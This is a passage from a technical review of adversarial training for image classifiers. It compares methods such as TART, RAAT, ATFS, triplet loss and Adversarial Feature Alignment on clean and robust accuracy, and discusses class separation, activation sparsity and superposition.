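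In each training batch, TART keeps the half of the perturbations with the largest components along the surface and trains on the other images unperturbed. The CIFAR-10 experiment used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a wide ResNet trained without data augmentation.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.72% | 0.0% | 55.97% | 0.32% |
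| Adversarial | 81.53% | 35.89% | 49.94% | 25.34% |
| TART | 83.47% | 36.58% | 53.19% | 25.11% |

TART recovered about a fifth of the lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about half on Tiny ImageNet, with almost no change in robustness. Part of this gain could come from training on clean images half the time. When Tsipras and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images equally on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 79.57% to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%. TART had no comparable drop in robustness, which suggests that the choice of images matters.

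To test whether the direction of the perturbations matters, Yi and colleagues compared the rule with its reverse on artificial data, where they knew the exact surface. They placed a hemisphere in a space of 100 to 400 dimensions and divided it into classes. They trained one network with attacks on the quarter of examples whose perturbations lay most along the surface, and another with attacks on the quarter whose perturbations lay least along it. The first network did better on both clean and attacked data in all 18 settings. In one of the hardest, its clean accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 70.5% for the second.

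This is decent evidence for the account, since both networks trained on the same share of attacked examples. But the hemisphere is a favourable case, because its classes differ only in their position on the surface. On CIFAR-10, batches whose perturbations lay more along the surface also tended to have a lower loss, so TART may work partly by picking weaker attacks.

The paper's theoretical argument adds little. Yi and colleagues prove that the error rates on clean and attacked data differ by at most four times the total variation distance (1 minus the overlap) between the two distributions. Error rates can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative when the overlap is 75% or less. For some attacks, the success of detectors implies an overlap of a few per cent.

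### Blaming perturbations that the embedding fails to reflect

*Robust Alignment* attributes the problem to how the network encodes perturbations. Wang and colleagues found that weaker attacks on images near the decision boundary raise clean accuracy and hardly affect robustness. They infer that the network never properly learns the information in the stronger perturbations, which then act as noise and complicate the boundary.

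Their remedy is an embedding that changes in step with the input. If Δ is the full perturbation and h the embedding at any layer, they want

> h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · [ h(x + Δ) − h(x) ] for every μ from 0 to 1

Half the perturbation should move the embedding half as far, in the same direction. By contrast, losses that pull attacked embeddings onto clean ones penalize any movement.

The equation doesn't involve classes, so it can't provide robustness by itself. The averaging classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' construction satisfies it exactly, since an average changes in proportion to its inputs, yet an attack succeeds against it 99.9% of the time. An embedding that didn't change under the perturbation would also satisfy the equation, with zero on both sides. Wang and colleagues also require the predicted label to stay the same, and any protection has to come from that condition.

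Their training method, RAAT, only approximates this goal. It weakens the attacks on images near the boundary and adds a new loss term. To compute the term, it makes two augmented copies of an image, attacks both and blends the results. The term trains the network to make its prediction for the blend match the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. The table compares RAAT with plain adversarial training and with Cons-AT, an earlier method that trains the network to make its predictions for two attacked copies agree.

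| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

RAAT improved both measures on both networks, but clean accuracy rose by 0.77 points on the smaller network and 0.05 on the larger one. On the smaller network, RAAT led Cons-AT by under 0.3 points on both measures, about the size of the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100 with the same network, RAAT raised clean accuracy from 56.56% to 58.53%, and Cons-AT also reached 58.53%.

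The finding about boundary images also has a simpler explanation. An attack can change the predicted label of these images with less than a tenth of the budget, so training probably can't make the network robust to full-budget attacks on them. Training on those attacks would then distort the decision boundary without making any more of the images robust, whether or not the embedding reflects the perturbation.

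## Class separation inside adversarially trained classifiers

Pixel distance is a poor guide to an image's class, so Park and colleagues repeated their separation and clustering measurements on embeddings, after the network has largely sorted the images by class. Their nearest-neighbour results are the most direct evidence that clean images of different classes overlap more after adversarial training. The separation and clustering factors predict accuracy poorly.

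### Separation and clustering in the penultimate layer

Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and compared the embeddings of clean test images with those of training images. They measured the distance between two embeddings by rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 and summing the absolute differences.

The separation factor is still the smallest distance between two classes, and the clustering factor is still the largest distance within one class. Each distance here is between a training image and a test image. The table gives the smallest separation factor over all pairs of classes and the largest clustering factor over all classes. Nearest-neighbour accuracy now uses distances between embeddings. In TRADES, β is the weight of the term that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images.

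| Training | Smallest separation | Largest clustering | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.358 | 23.496 | 92.65% | 92.87% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.970 | 22.659 | 81.80% | 83.77% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 1.789 | 21.980 | 86.93% | 86.49% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 1.516 | 22.743 | 81.15% | 80.84% |

Under PGD adversarial training, nearest-neighbour accuracy fell by 10.9 points and the network's own accuracy by 9.1 points. Park and colleagues conclude that misaligned embeddings cause the network's errors.

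### Why the extreme distances don't track accuracy

If every separation factor were larger than every clustering factor, the nearest neighbour would always have the right class. All four networks are far from meeting this condition. The paper's text describes separation as much larger than clustering, but its table shows the reverse. In the normally trained network, the largest clustering factor is 17 times the smallest separation factor. Even its two most distant classes are only 9.0 apart at their closest point, while its tightest class is 20.2 across. The nearest neighbour is still right for 92.65% of test images, so failing the condition does not imply many errors.

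The smallest class separation also ranks the networks wrongly by clean accuracy. It is larger for TRADES with β = 1 than for normal training, although the TRADES network is 6.4 points less accurate. The mismatch is worse with a wide ResNet, where the smallest separation was 0.814 after normal training and 1.341 after adversarial training, while clean accuracy was 95.72% and 86.90%, respectively. Dividing the separation by the clustering factor, to allow for spread, doesn't correct the ranking, because the wide network's ratio is still higher after adversarial training (0.090) than after normal training (0.056).

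These factors fail because each depends on a single pair of images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and each can be compared with 45,000 training images from other classes. The smallest separation is therefore the minimum of 450 million distances, and one unusual photograph can determine it. In the example of two bell curves on a line, with 1,000 trucks and 1,000 birds, the closest truck and bird would typically be less than a thousandth of a standard deviation apart whether the error rate was 2.3% or 15.9%.

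The effect of adversarial training on separation also depends on how distance is measured. By straight-line distance, the smallest separation on the ResNet-18 was 0.346 after normal training and 0.186 after adversarial training. By the largest difference in any one entry, it was smaller after normal training (0.019) than after adversarial training (0.027).

Averaging over all images avoids the problem of extreme pairs. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) shows that late in normal training, the variation within classes almost vanishes relative to the variation between class means. Su and colleagues found a similar pattern on the training images of adversarially trained networks, with class means spread out at nearly equal angles. Those networks had perfect training accuracy, so they differ from Park and colleagues' networks. Still, the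 two results together suggest that classes can be well separated on training images but overlap on test images, which would make class overlap a failure to generalise.

Average distances can also be unreliable measures of class separation. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, tried several measures of class separation on normally trained image classifiers. With some of them, including distances between activations, classes sometimes appeared better separated in untrained networks or networks trained on random labels than in properly trained ones. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), a mainly theoretical study in which feature separability is central, also notes that separability is hard to quantify on real data.

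### What nearest-neighbour accuracy adds

Nearest-neighbour accuracy tracks the network's accuracy much more closely, perhaps too closely to explain it. In the 2019 study with the attacked trucks and clean birds, Mao and colleagues classified each image by a vote among its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space of an adversarially trained wide ResNet. This method classified 87.06% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87.14% for the network itself. Because the final layer is linear, a network that classifies well usually has an embedding in which neighbours share a class. Saying that neighbours more often belong to the wrong class is therefore close to saying that the network makes more errors.

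Nearest-neighbour accuracy fell from 92.65% to 81.80% with adversarial training. This measure doesn't use the final layer, so the embedding itself must separate clean images less well. If training had only moved the boundary into the region of the clean birds, their nearest neighbours would still be birds, and accuracy would have stayed near 92.65%. By contrast, in the network with one embedding and two final layers, a classifier trained on clean images recovered most of the lost accuracy. That network had also trained on clean images, which may be why its embedding still separated them.

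However, nearest-neighbour accuracy can understate how well an embedding separates classes. It often falls well below the network's accuracy when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, Park and colleagues report 50.76% for the nearest neighbour and 57.69% for the adversarially trained network. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Mao and colleagues report 36.6% and 44.77%. In both cases, a flat boundary could use information that neighbour distances did not capture.

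The two methods can also be right about different images. Park and colleagues report that the nearest neighbour's class matched the network's prediction for 96.54% of clean CIFAR-10 images after normal training, but only 76.56% after adversarial training. Given the accuracies above, that second figure implies that at least 5% of test images had a nearest neighbour of the right class and were still misclassified by the network. That is about a third of its errors, which nearest-neighbour overlap therefore can't explain. (The agreement rates may not be reliable, since those for another method contradict its accuracies.)

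Even where clean classes overlap more, the cause may be something else. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes an alternative explanation from Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks rely on features that predict the class but are easy to attack. If a network gave up these features to become robust, its clean classes would overlap, as in the earlier example with two features. Pushing the classes apart on the training images would not restore the lost information.

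### Features that are loose within classes and close between them

*Enhancing Adversarial Training with Feature Separability* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes two faults in adversarially trained embeddings. Images of the same class are not similar enough ("low intra-class feature similarity"), and images of different classes are too similar ("conservative inter-classes feature variance"). Either fault would increase class overlap.

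The evidence that adversarial training causes these faults is a set of t-SNE plots of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in which the classes form clear clusters after normal training and mixed ones after adversarial training. The paper also reports average similarities within and between classes, which are better evidence than the plots, but only for networks adversarially trained with and without the proposed remedy. The averages therefore don't show how either network differs from a normally trained one.

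Adversarial training with feature separability (ATFS) addresses this problem by adding a term to the loss. For each clean or attacked image, the term rewards similarity to the other version of the same image and to other images of its class, relative to its similarity to everything in the batch. This pulls an attacked image of a truck towards its clean original and all other trucks in the batch, and away from the birds.

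The averages moved as intended, with higher similarity within classes and lower similarity between them. Clean accuracy nevertheless fell in all three settings where Li and colleagues added the term to plain adversarial training:

| Images and network | Clean, without ATFS | Clean, with ATFS | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.27% | 83.74% | 46.30% | 48.03% |
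| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 91.49% | 89.95% | 44.07% | 45.89% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 87.20% | 85.27% | 44.04% | 51.60% |

These numbers don't support the abstract's claim of a significant improvement in both clean and robust performance. With other base methods, the effect on clean accuracy was mixed. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 0.24 points with TRADES and fell by 0.28 with MART, which puts more weight on misclassified images.

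Boundary thickness, roughly the distance across the boundary region between two classes, was 2.21 for plain adversarial training, 2.60 for MART, 3.04 for TRADES and 3.23 for ATFS. A thicker boundary makes attacks harder, but plain adversarial training, which had the thinnest boundary, had the highest clean accuracy of the four.

### Pushing attacked images out of the wrong class

Mao and colleagues focused on wrong-class overlap. Their method, triplet loss adversarial training, works on three images at a time: an attacked image a, a clean image p from its true class, and a clean image n from another class. With D for the distance between embeddings, which depends only on the angle between them, the added loss is

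> max( 0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α )

The loss is zero once the attacked truck is closer to the clean truck than to the clean bird by at least the margin α. Most birds are already far enough away to make the loss zero, so the network would learn nothing from them. The method therefore picks the closest image from another class in a random batch.

To check whether this moved attacked images out of the wrong class, they used the ratio mentioned earlier, which divides the distance from misclassified attacked images to clean images of the wrong class by the distance among those clean images. A higher ratio means less overlap with the wrong class. "Logit pairing" is an earlier method that pulls together the class scores of a clean image and its attacked copy.

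| Training | Ratio, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ratio, CIFAR-10, 25/255 | Clean, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-10 | Ratio, Tiny ImageNet, 8/255 | Clean, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.053 | 1.007 | 87.14% | 45.21% | 0.995 | 44.77% |
| Logit pairing | 1.038 | 1.210 | 89.79% | 45.98% | 0.991 | 41.53% |
| Triplet loss | 1.093 | 1.390 | 86.21% | 50.03% | 0.994 | 40.89% |

On CIFAR-10, the triplet loss raised the ratio and improved accuracy under PGD (with 20 random restarts) by almost five points, but clean accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with plain adversarial training. Logit pairing had the lowest ratio at the standard budget, which means it had the most wrong-class overlap by this measure. It also had the highest clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the triplet loss hardly changed the ratio, and clean accuracy fell by almost four points.

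The ratio covers only successful attacks. A method that protects the easy images leaves a harder set misclassified, so the ratio compares the three networks on different sets of images.

The difference of 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 is too small to prove that the triplet loss harms clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues varied the size of the batch from which the method picks the clean image of another class. Clean accuracy was 81.02% with a batch of 1 (a random choice), and 86.38%, 88.32%, 86.71% and 87.45% with batches of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. The batches of 500 and 2,000 gave higher clean accuracy than plain adversarial training. Accuracy shows no trend above a batch of 250, which suggests that chance alone can change it by about a point.

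### Removing the nearest competitor

A more recent method, from *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, finds the nearest training example of another class for each image and is meant to remove the part of the image's feature vector that points towards that example. The Fisher score compares the spread between classes with the spread within them. On attacked CIFAR-100 images from ten classes, it was 0.46 with this step and 0.13 without it. The silhouette score, which is negative when points are on average closer to another class than to their own, was 0.009 with the step and −0.008 without it. Both silhouette scores are so near zero that the classes must still overlap heavily under attack.

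The better Fisher score came with only a small gain in clean accuracy over MART, the method it builds on. On CIFAR-100, the new method reached 55.43%, compared with 55.03% for MART and 57.27% for plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it reached 81.26%, compared with 80.70% for MART and 82.78% for plain adversarial training.

It is also doubtful that the gains come from removing overlap. With z for the image's vector and n for the neighbour's, the published formula is

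> z̃ = z − λ · ( z·n / ‖z‖² ) · z

The step subtracts a multiple of z itself, so it shortens z without changing its direction. Removing the neighbour's direction would require subtracting a multiple of n. With the paper's λ of 0.001 and a neighbour similar to the image, z shrinks by about 0.1%, which should hardly affect training. Unless the code differs from the formula, something else probably produced the higher Fisher score.

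Pushing classes apart could also do harm. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* distinguishes features that belong to one class from features that several classes share, as cars and trucks share wheels. Early in adversarial training, the network learns both kinds. Later it reduces its training loss further by relying less on the shared features, and its robust accuracy on test images drops. Training with softer labels from a teacher network helps, according to the paper, because those labels preserve information about shared features. These findings concern robust accuracy, not clean accuracy, but a loss that penalises every similarity between cars and trucks could discourage the same useful features.

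### Adversarial Feature Alignment

Park and colleagues' own remedy has by far the best clean accuracy of the methods that push classes apart. Adversarial Feature Alignment (AFA) trains the feature extractor without a classifier, using a contrastive loss. For an attacked image with embedding z′, the loss is

> − average over p of ln [ exp(z′·z_p / τ) / Σₐ exp(z′·zₐ / τ) ]

Here p runs over the clean images of the same class in the batch, a runs over all the clean images in the batch, and τ is 0.5. A small extra network first maps the embeddings to vectors of length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. Suppose the batch contains one clean truck and one clean bird. If an attacked truck has a similarity of 0.9 to the clean truck and 0.1 to the bird, the loss is 0.18. If the attack reverses these similarities, the loss is 1.78.

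In each training step, PGD first changes the pixels to maximise this loss, which moves the image away from its own class and towards the others. The extractor then learns to minimise the loss on the attacked images, together with a similar loss on clean ones. After 400 epochs, Park and colleagues freeze the extractor and train only the final linear layer, on PGD images.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, AFA reached 91.01% clean accuracy, less than two points below normal training, and 52.05% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its smallest separation (3.674) was higher than that of any other method in the paper, and its largest clustering factor (18.095) was lower.

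An experiment with the weights of the two losses is more informative about overlap than these factors. In every row of the table, the final layer was trained on attacked images with the extractor frozen:

| Weight of clean loss | Weight of attacked loss | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31.51% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 57.52% | 42.66% |
| 2 | 1 | 78.81% | 54.28% |
| 1 | 1 | 87.19% | 53.48% |
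| 1 | 2 | 91.01% | 57.77% |
| 1 | 8 | 88.98% | 53.58% |
| 0 | 1 | 90.94% | 54.07% |

The extractor in the first row was trained without attacked images. Park and colleagues also trained an extractor with this clean loss and added a final layer trained on clean images, and that network reached 93.44% clean accuracy. Its smallest separation between clean classes was 3.547, almost as large as AFA's. The embedding therefore separated clean images very well, so the loss of 62 points must have come from the final layer.

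This is what the label-conflict argument predicts when the embedding can't change. As the extractor puts more weight on attacked images, clean and robust accuracy at first rise together, because fewer attacked images remain in the wrong class. (In the first row, the attack was so strong that the final layer may simply have failed to learn, rather than giving up birds to save trucks.)

AFA's nearest-neighbour accuracy does not fit the explanation that AFA works by reducing class overlap. On CIFAR-10 it was 82.95%, only about one percentage point above plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 it was 35.65%, the lowest of the seven methods measured, although the network's own accuracy of 66.14% was the highest among the methods that use adversarial training.

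At least one of the published figures for AFA must be wrong or come from a different network. Park and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour classification agreed with the AFA network on 95.34% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The two methods could then differ in accuracy by at most 4.66 points, but the reported accuracies differ by 8.06. The CIFAR-100 figures also conflict, because agreement of 70.72% allows a difference of at most 29.28 points and the reported difference is 30.49.

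### Were the baselines well tuned?

AFA is the exception among these remedies. The table compares each remedy with the result for plain adversarial training reported in the same paper. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, except for the triplet loss, where it is measured under PGD.

| Remedy, CIFAR-10 | Clean, plain | Clean, remedy | Robust, plain | Robust, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
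| Triplet loss | 87.14% | 86.21% | 45.21% | 50.03% |
| ATFS | 84.27% | 83.74% | 46.30% | 48.03% |
| Projection removal | 82.78% | 81.26% | 47.63% | 49.14% |
| AFA | 83.77% | 91.01% | 38.15% | 52.05% |

Park and colleagues' baseline is unusually weak under AutoAttack. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture three times with plain adversarial training and got 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation below half a point on both. Against that baseline, AFA's 14-point lead in robustness would shrink to about 5 points, but its lead in clean accuracy would not shrink, because Park and colleagues' baseline has typical clean accuracy.

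AFA also trained its extractor for longer, with 400 epochs compared with 76 for plain adversarial training. The two contrastive methods in the same comparison also trained for 400 epochs but reached only 80.24% and 83.78% clean accuracy, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gain.

A replication would be useful for other reasons too. AFA's reported accuracy rose slightly when the PGD attack took more steps, which can happen when an attack is not working properly, although AutoAttack is a more reliable test. In a comparison of image augmentation methods, AFA's standard configuration had 88.93% clean accuracy instead of 91.01%. The weights of 1 and 2 were the best in the table above, whose accuracies were measured on test images, so choosing them may have favoured AFA slightly.

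More recent results make AFA look even more unusual. Wang and colleagues compared 12 methods, including their own, on a close variant of ResNet-18. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 78.70% to 85.50%, and the most robust network had 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% under AutoAttack. AFA's published figures are higher than those of all 12 methods on both measures, but the comparison didn't include AFA. The comparison in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* also omits AFA, but it includes AR-AT, which reached 87.82% clean accuracy with no term that pushes classes apart.

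Against a stronger baseline, AFA's advantage in clean accuracy was much smaller. Park and colleagues combined AFA with TRADES on a wide ResNet and added a million images from a diffusion model to the training set. Clean accuracy was 91.79%, compared with 90.91% for TRADES alone with the same images, batch size and number of epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.94% with AFA and 63.07% without it. The larger network and extra images may have already solved most of the problem that AFA addresses. That would fit the view that class overlap on test images comes from poor generalisation.

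## How sparse the activations are

Adversarial training changes where a network's embeddings lie and how many of its units respond to an image. Some papers link the second change to lower clean accuracy.

"Sparsity" can describe either the activations or the data. Activations are sparse if few units are active for each input. Data are sparse if few data points lie in each region of the space. Data sparsity matters for clean accuracy too. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when the training set was small, particularly on MNIST, but lowered it when data were plentiful. (*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) uses the word in yet another way, for how rare successful perturbations are around an input.)

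### Counting active units

The simplest measure of activation sparsity is L0, the number of nonzero entries in a vector. For the embedding (0, 2.1, 0, 0, 0.4, 0, 0, 1.3), L0 is 3 and the share of active units is 3/8, or 37.5%. Exact zeros are common because many networks use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Some papers count only values above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this embedding has two active units.

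Dense embeddings share more active units by chance alone. If each of 512 units is active for a random 10% of images, two images share about 5 active units on average. At 90%, they share about 415. This need not mean that the classes overlap:

| Code | Truck | Bird | Shared active units | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Dense | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3, 3) | 4 | 4 | 0.6 |

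The dense vectors are the sparse ones with 1 added to every entry. This doesn't change the distance between truck and bird or the best flat boundary, which compares the sum of the first two entries with the sum of the last two. But it raises the cosine similarity, so overlap measured by angles can increase just because the activations have become denser.

### Denser feature maps after adversarial training

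Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, compared activations in normally and adversarially trained image networks. Each channel of a convolutional network produces a feature map, a grid with one value for each position in the image. They called a map densely active if at least 95% of its values exceeded an activation threshold, and counted the maps that were densely active for every image in the dataset. Adversarially trained networks had more of these maps on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the number usually grew with the attack budget.

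Adversarially trained networks also had more redundant maps, meaning active maps with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to another map. This may partly reflect the first finding, because cosine similarity rises with density. If the dense code above had 10 added to every entry instead of 1, truck and bird would have a similarity of 0.98.

Carletti and colleagues suggest that both changes reduce the network's effective capacity. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so it has no effect on a map that is always positive, and near-duplicate maps waste channels. The network would then have to rely on simpler features such as colour. To test this, they replaced every CIFAR-10 test image with a plain square of its average colour. Guessing would classify 10% of the squares correctly. A normally trained ResNet-18 classified 8.00% correctly, and one trained with a budget of 2 classified 17.57%.

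They also froze the adversarially trained networks and retrained only the final layer on clean images. The budgets limit the total size of the perturbation.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, budget | Clean, original | Clean, retrained | Robust, original | Robust, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.34% | 88.78% | 68.30% | 67.16% |
| 1 | 80.14% | 82.53% | 51.44% | 46.77% |
| 2 | 64.43% | 72.23% | 33.38% | 20.36% |
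| 4 | 46.54% | 56.48% | 16.26% | 4.87% |

Retraining the final layer doesn't change the density of the feature maps, so density can't explain the accuracy that retraining recovered, which was 10 points at the largest budget. It could explain some of the remaining loss. Retraining recovered much less on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 3 went from 62.83% to 64.06%, still nine points below the same architecture trained with a budget of 0.5.

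### More features than units

A unit is not the same thing as a feature. Many researchers think of a feature, such as "has wheels", as a direction in embedding space, so that an embedding h is a weighted sum of feature directions:

> h = Σ aᵢ fᵢ

Here aᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and fᵢ is its direction. A space of 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more features than that if their directions aren't all at right angles, which is called superposition. This causes interference, where activating one feature also slightly activates the features whose directions are close to its own.

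Interference does little harm when few features are active at once. Suppose 100 features each have a dot product of 0.1 with a target feature. A clean image that activates three of them at strength 1 adds 0.3 to the target, and the network can learn to ignore anything below 0.4. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 adds 1.0 to the target. The attacker's change to the activations has a length of 1, compared with 1.7 for the three clean activations.

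*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed this link between superposition and attacks. In its small artificial networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiments with a model that squeezes 100 input features x into 20 units and tries to reconstruct them:

> x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

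Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction of one feature. The column for a stored feature has a length close to 1, so dividing the sum of the squared weights by the model's 20 dimensions gives the number of features per dimension. The model stores more features when each is active less often. Gorton and Lewis used this to control superposition, training 30 models on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time.

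Vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99 with features per dimension under the attack from the 2022 paper. Under a more standard gradient attack, vulnerability also rose with superposition, but it dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension and roughly halved the average interference. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their feature counts, so the arrangement of the features probably also matters.

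### Feature counts in a real network

The true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, like the one in the SAEgis detector. With h for the embedding, z for its list of features and ĥ for the embedding rebuilt from them, training minimises

> ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps the features sparse. Some versions drop the second term and allow only a fixed number of active features.

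Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. When limited to 8, 16 or 32 active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the embeddings of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition, and say they have no alternative hypothesis. The redundancy that Carletti and colleagues report could be another cause, since near-duplicate channels are easy to rebuild from a few features whether or not the network uses superposition.

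They also counted the active autoencoder features for 100,000 images of each kind:

| Layer | Clean | One-step attack | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.12 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.28 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.23 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.39 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.79 |

PGD images activate many more features than clean ones in the last stage, as expected if the attack works by nudging many interfering features at once. The number of active features alone would separate the two groups fairly well. The published standard errors imply standard deviations of about 22 for clean images and 36 for PGD images. With those values, a threshold at 210 features would misclassify at most about 6% of either group, whatever the shape of the distributions. For the one-step attack, the averages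 differ by only two features, so the count would be almost useless for distinguishing attacked images from clean ones.

On 15 September 2025, Gorton and Lewis corrected a bug in their plotting code that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images. The figures above come from the corrected version. In its text, the one-step increase still stays near 1.3 through stage 3, but in the table it is 1.10 for stage 2 and 1.03 for stage 3.

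### Which features adversarial training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same 100-feature model to find out which features are dropped. A feature counted as dropped if its column in W was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than normally trained ones, and the dropped features tended to interfere more with the others.

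Elimadi then built a dataset with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Normal training dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is exact partly because the weak features are so weak. The attack budget was 10% of the average length of an input, or about 0.95 when features are zero 90% of the time. That is almost five times the largest value a weak feature can take, so the attacker can erase or fake any weak feature, and a model gains little robustness by storing them. Features of intermediate strength would be a harder test.

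Elimadi tested four levels of sparsity, with features at zero 78%, 80%, 88% and 90% of the time, and left out the extremes because the two kinds of training differ only in a middle range. At 70%, an average of 30 features are active at once and compete for 20 units, and interference is so harmful that both kinds of model drop most features. At 98%, only two are active on average, so interference is rare and both kinds keep every feature. The experiments don't show how sparse the features of a real image network would be.

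Dropping features also harms performance on clean inputs, because the model can no longer reconstruct the dropped features. Overlap doesn't cause this harm, since the model has no classes and no boundary for an attacked input to cross. In Elimadi's data the harm would be small, because the 70 weak features account for only about 0.3% of an input's squared length when features are zero 90% of the time.

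### Dense mixtures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that adversarial training mostly cleans features instead of dropping them. They assume that each input combines about k of d possible features, plus noise. Normal training then gives a typical useful unit weights of roughly this form:

> one feature direction + (k/d) × a sum of all the other feature directions, each with a plus or minus sign

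The second part is the "dense mixture", which accumulates because each gradient descent step moves the weights slightly towards everything that correlates with the label.

With d = 10,000 and k = 28, and ignoring constants, a clean input of length 1 activates only 28 features. Their small contributions largely cancel, so the mixture adds about 0.003 to the unit's value. A perturbation of the same length along the mixture adds 0.28, about 100 times as much. The mixture therefore hardly affects clean accuracy, but an attacker can exploit its direction.

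For a two-layer network on data like this, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that normal training reaches almost perfect clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Adversarial training then removes the mixtures and reaches almost perfect robust accuracy. This implies almost perfect clean accuracy too, so the theory has no trade-off between the two. But the clean accuracy of their ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 was 93.9% after normal training and 71.6% after adversarial training at 8/255. Something other than the removal of mixtures must have caused that drop.

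*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025) proposes that the mixtures stop adversarial training from learning some useful features at all. Suppose 60% of trucks show both wheels and a cargo bed, 20% show only wheels and 20% show only a cargo bed. The network has learned to recognise wheels and begins to learn cargo beds. At first, the new feature comes with a large dense mixture, which the attacker can use.

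With the values Zhou and Pei choose as an illustration, the new feature changes the probability of the right answer under attack as follows:

| Attacked trucks | Share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bed only | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Wheels only | 20% | 52% | 52% |
| Both | 60% | 52% | 21% |

If the network learns about cargo beds, the trucks with both features lose more than the others gain, because the attacker can exploit two mixtures. Learning this feature therefore reduces the loss in normal training but not in adversarial training. If the network also missed one of two bird features in the same way, it would recognise nothing in 20% of clean images. Guessing on those would limit clean accuracy to 90%.

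This can happen even if no attacked truck lies among clean birds. The unrecognised trucks and birds would still overlap with each other in embedding space, as the classes did in the earlier example with two features.

### Fewer features but denser units

A network can store fewer features and still have denser activations. For example, one network could store four features on one unit each, so that an image with one feature activates one unit in four. Another could store only two features but spread each across all four units, as in the dense code (3, 3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3, 3), so that an image with one feature activates every unit.

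The "purer" weights that Allen-Zhu and Li describe are also consistent with this. They needed fewer features to reconstruct images when the features came from an adversarially trained network. This measures how efficiently a set of features can describe an image, while Carletti and colleagues measured how often the network's own units are active.

A harder result to reconcile is that adversarial training sometimes increases the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained sparse autoencoders on a range of networks and calculated the share pᵢ of total activation that each feature accounts for. They define the effective number of features as

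> F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Four equally used features give F = 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, F is only 1.2.

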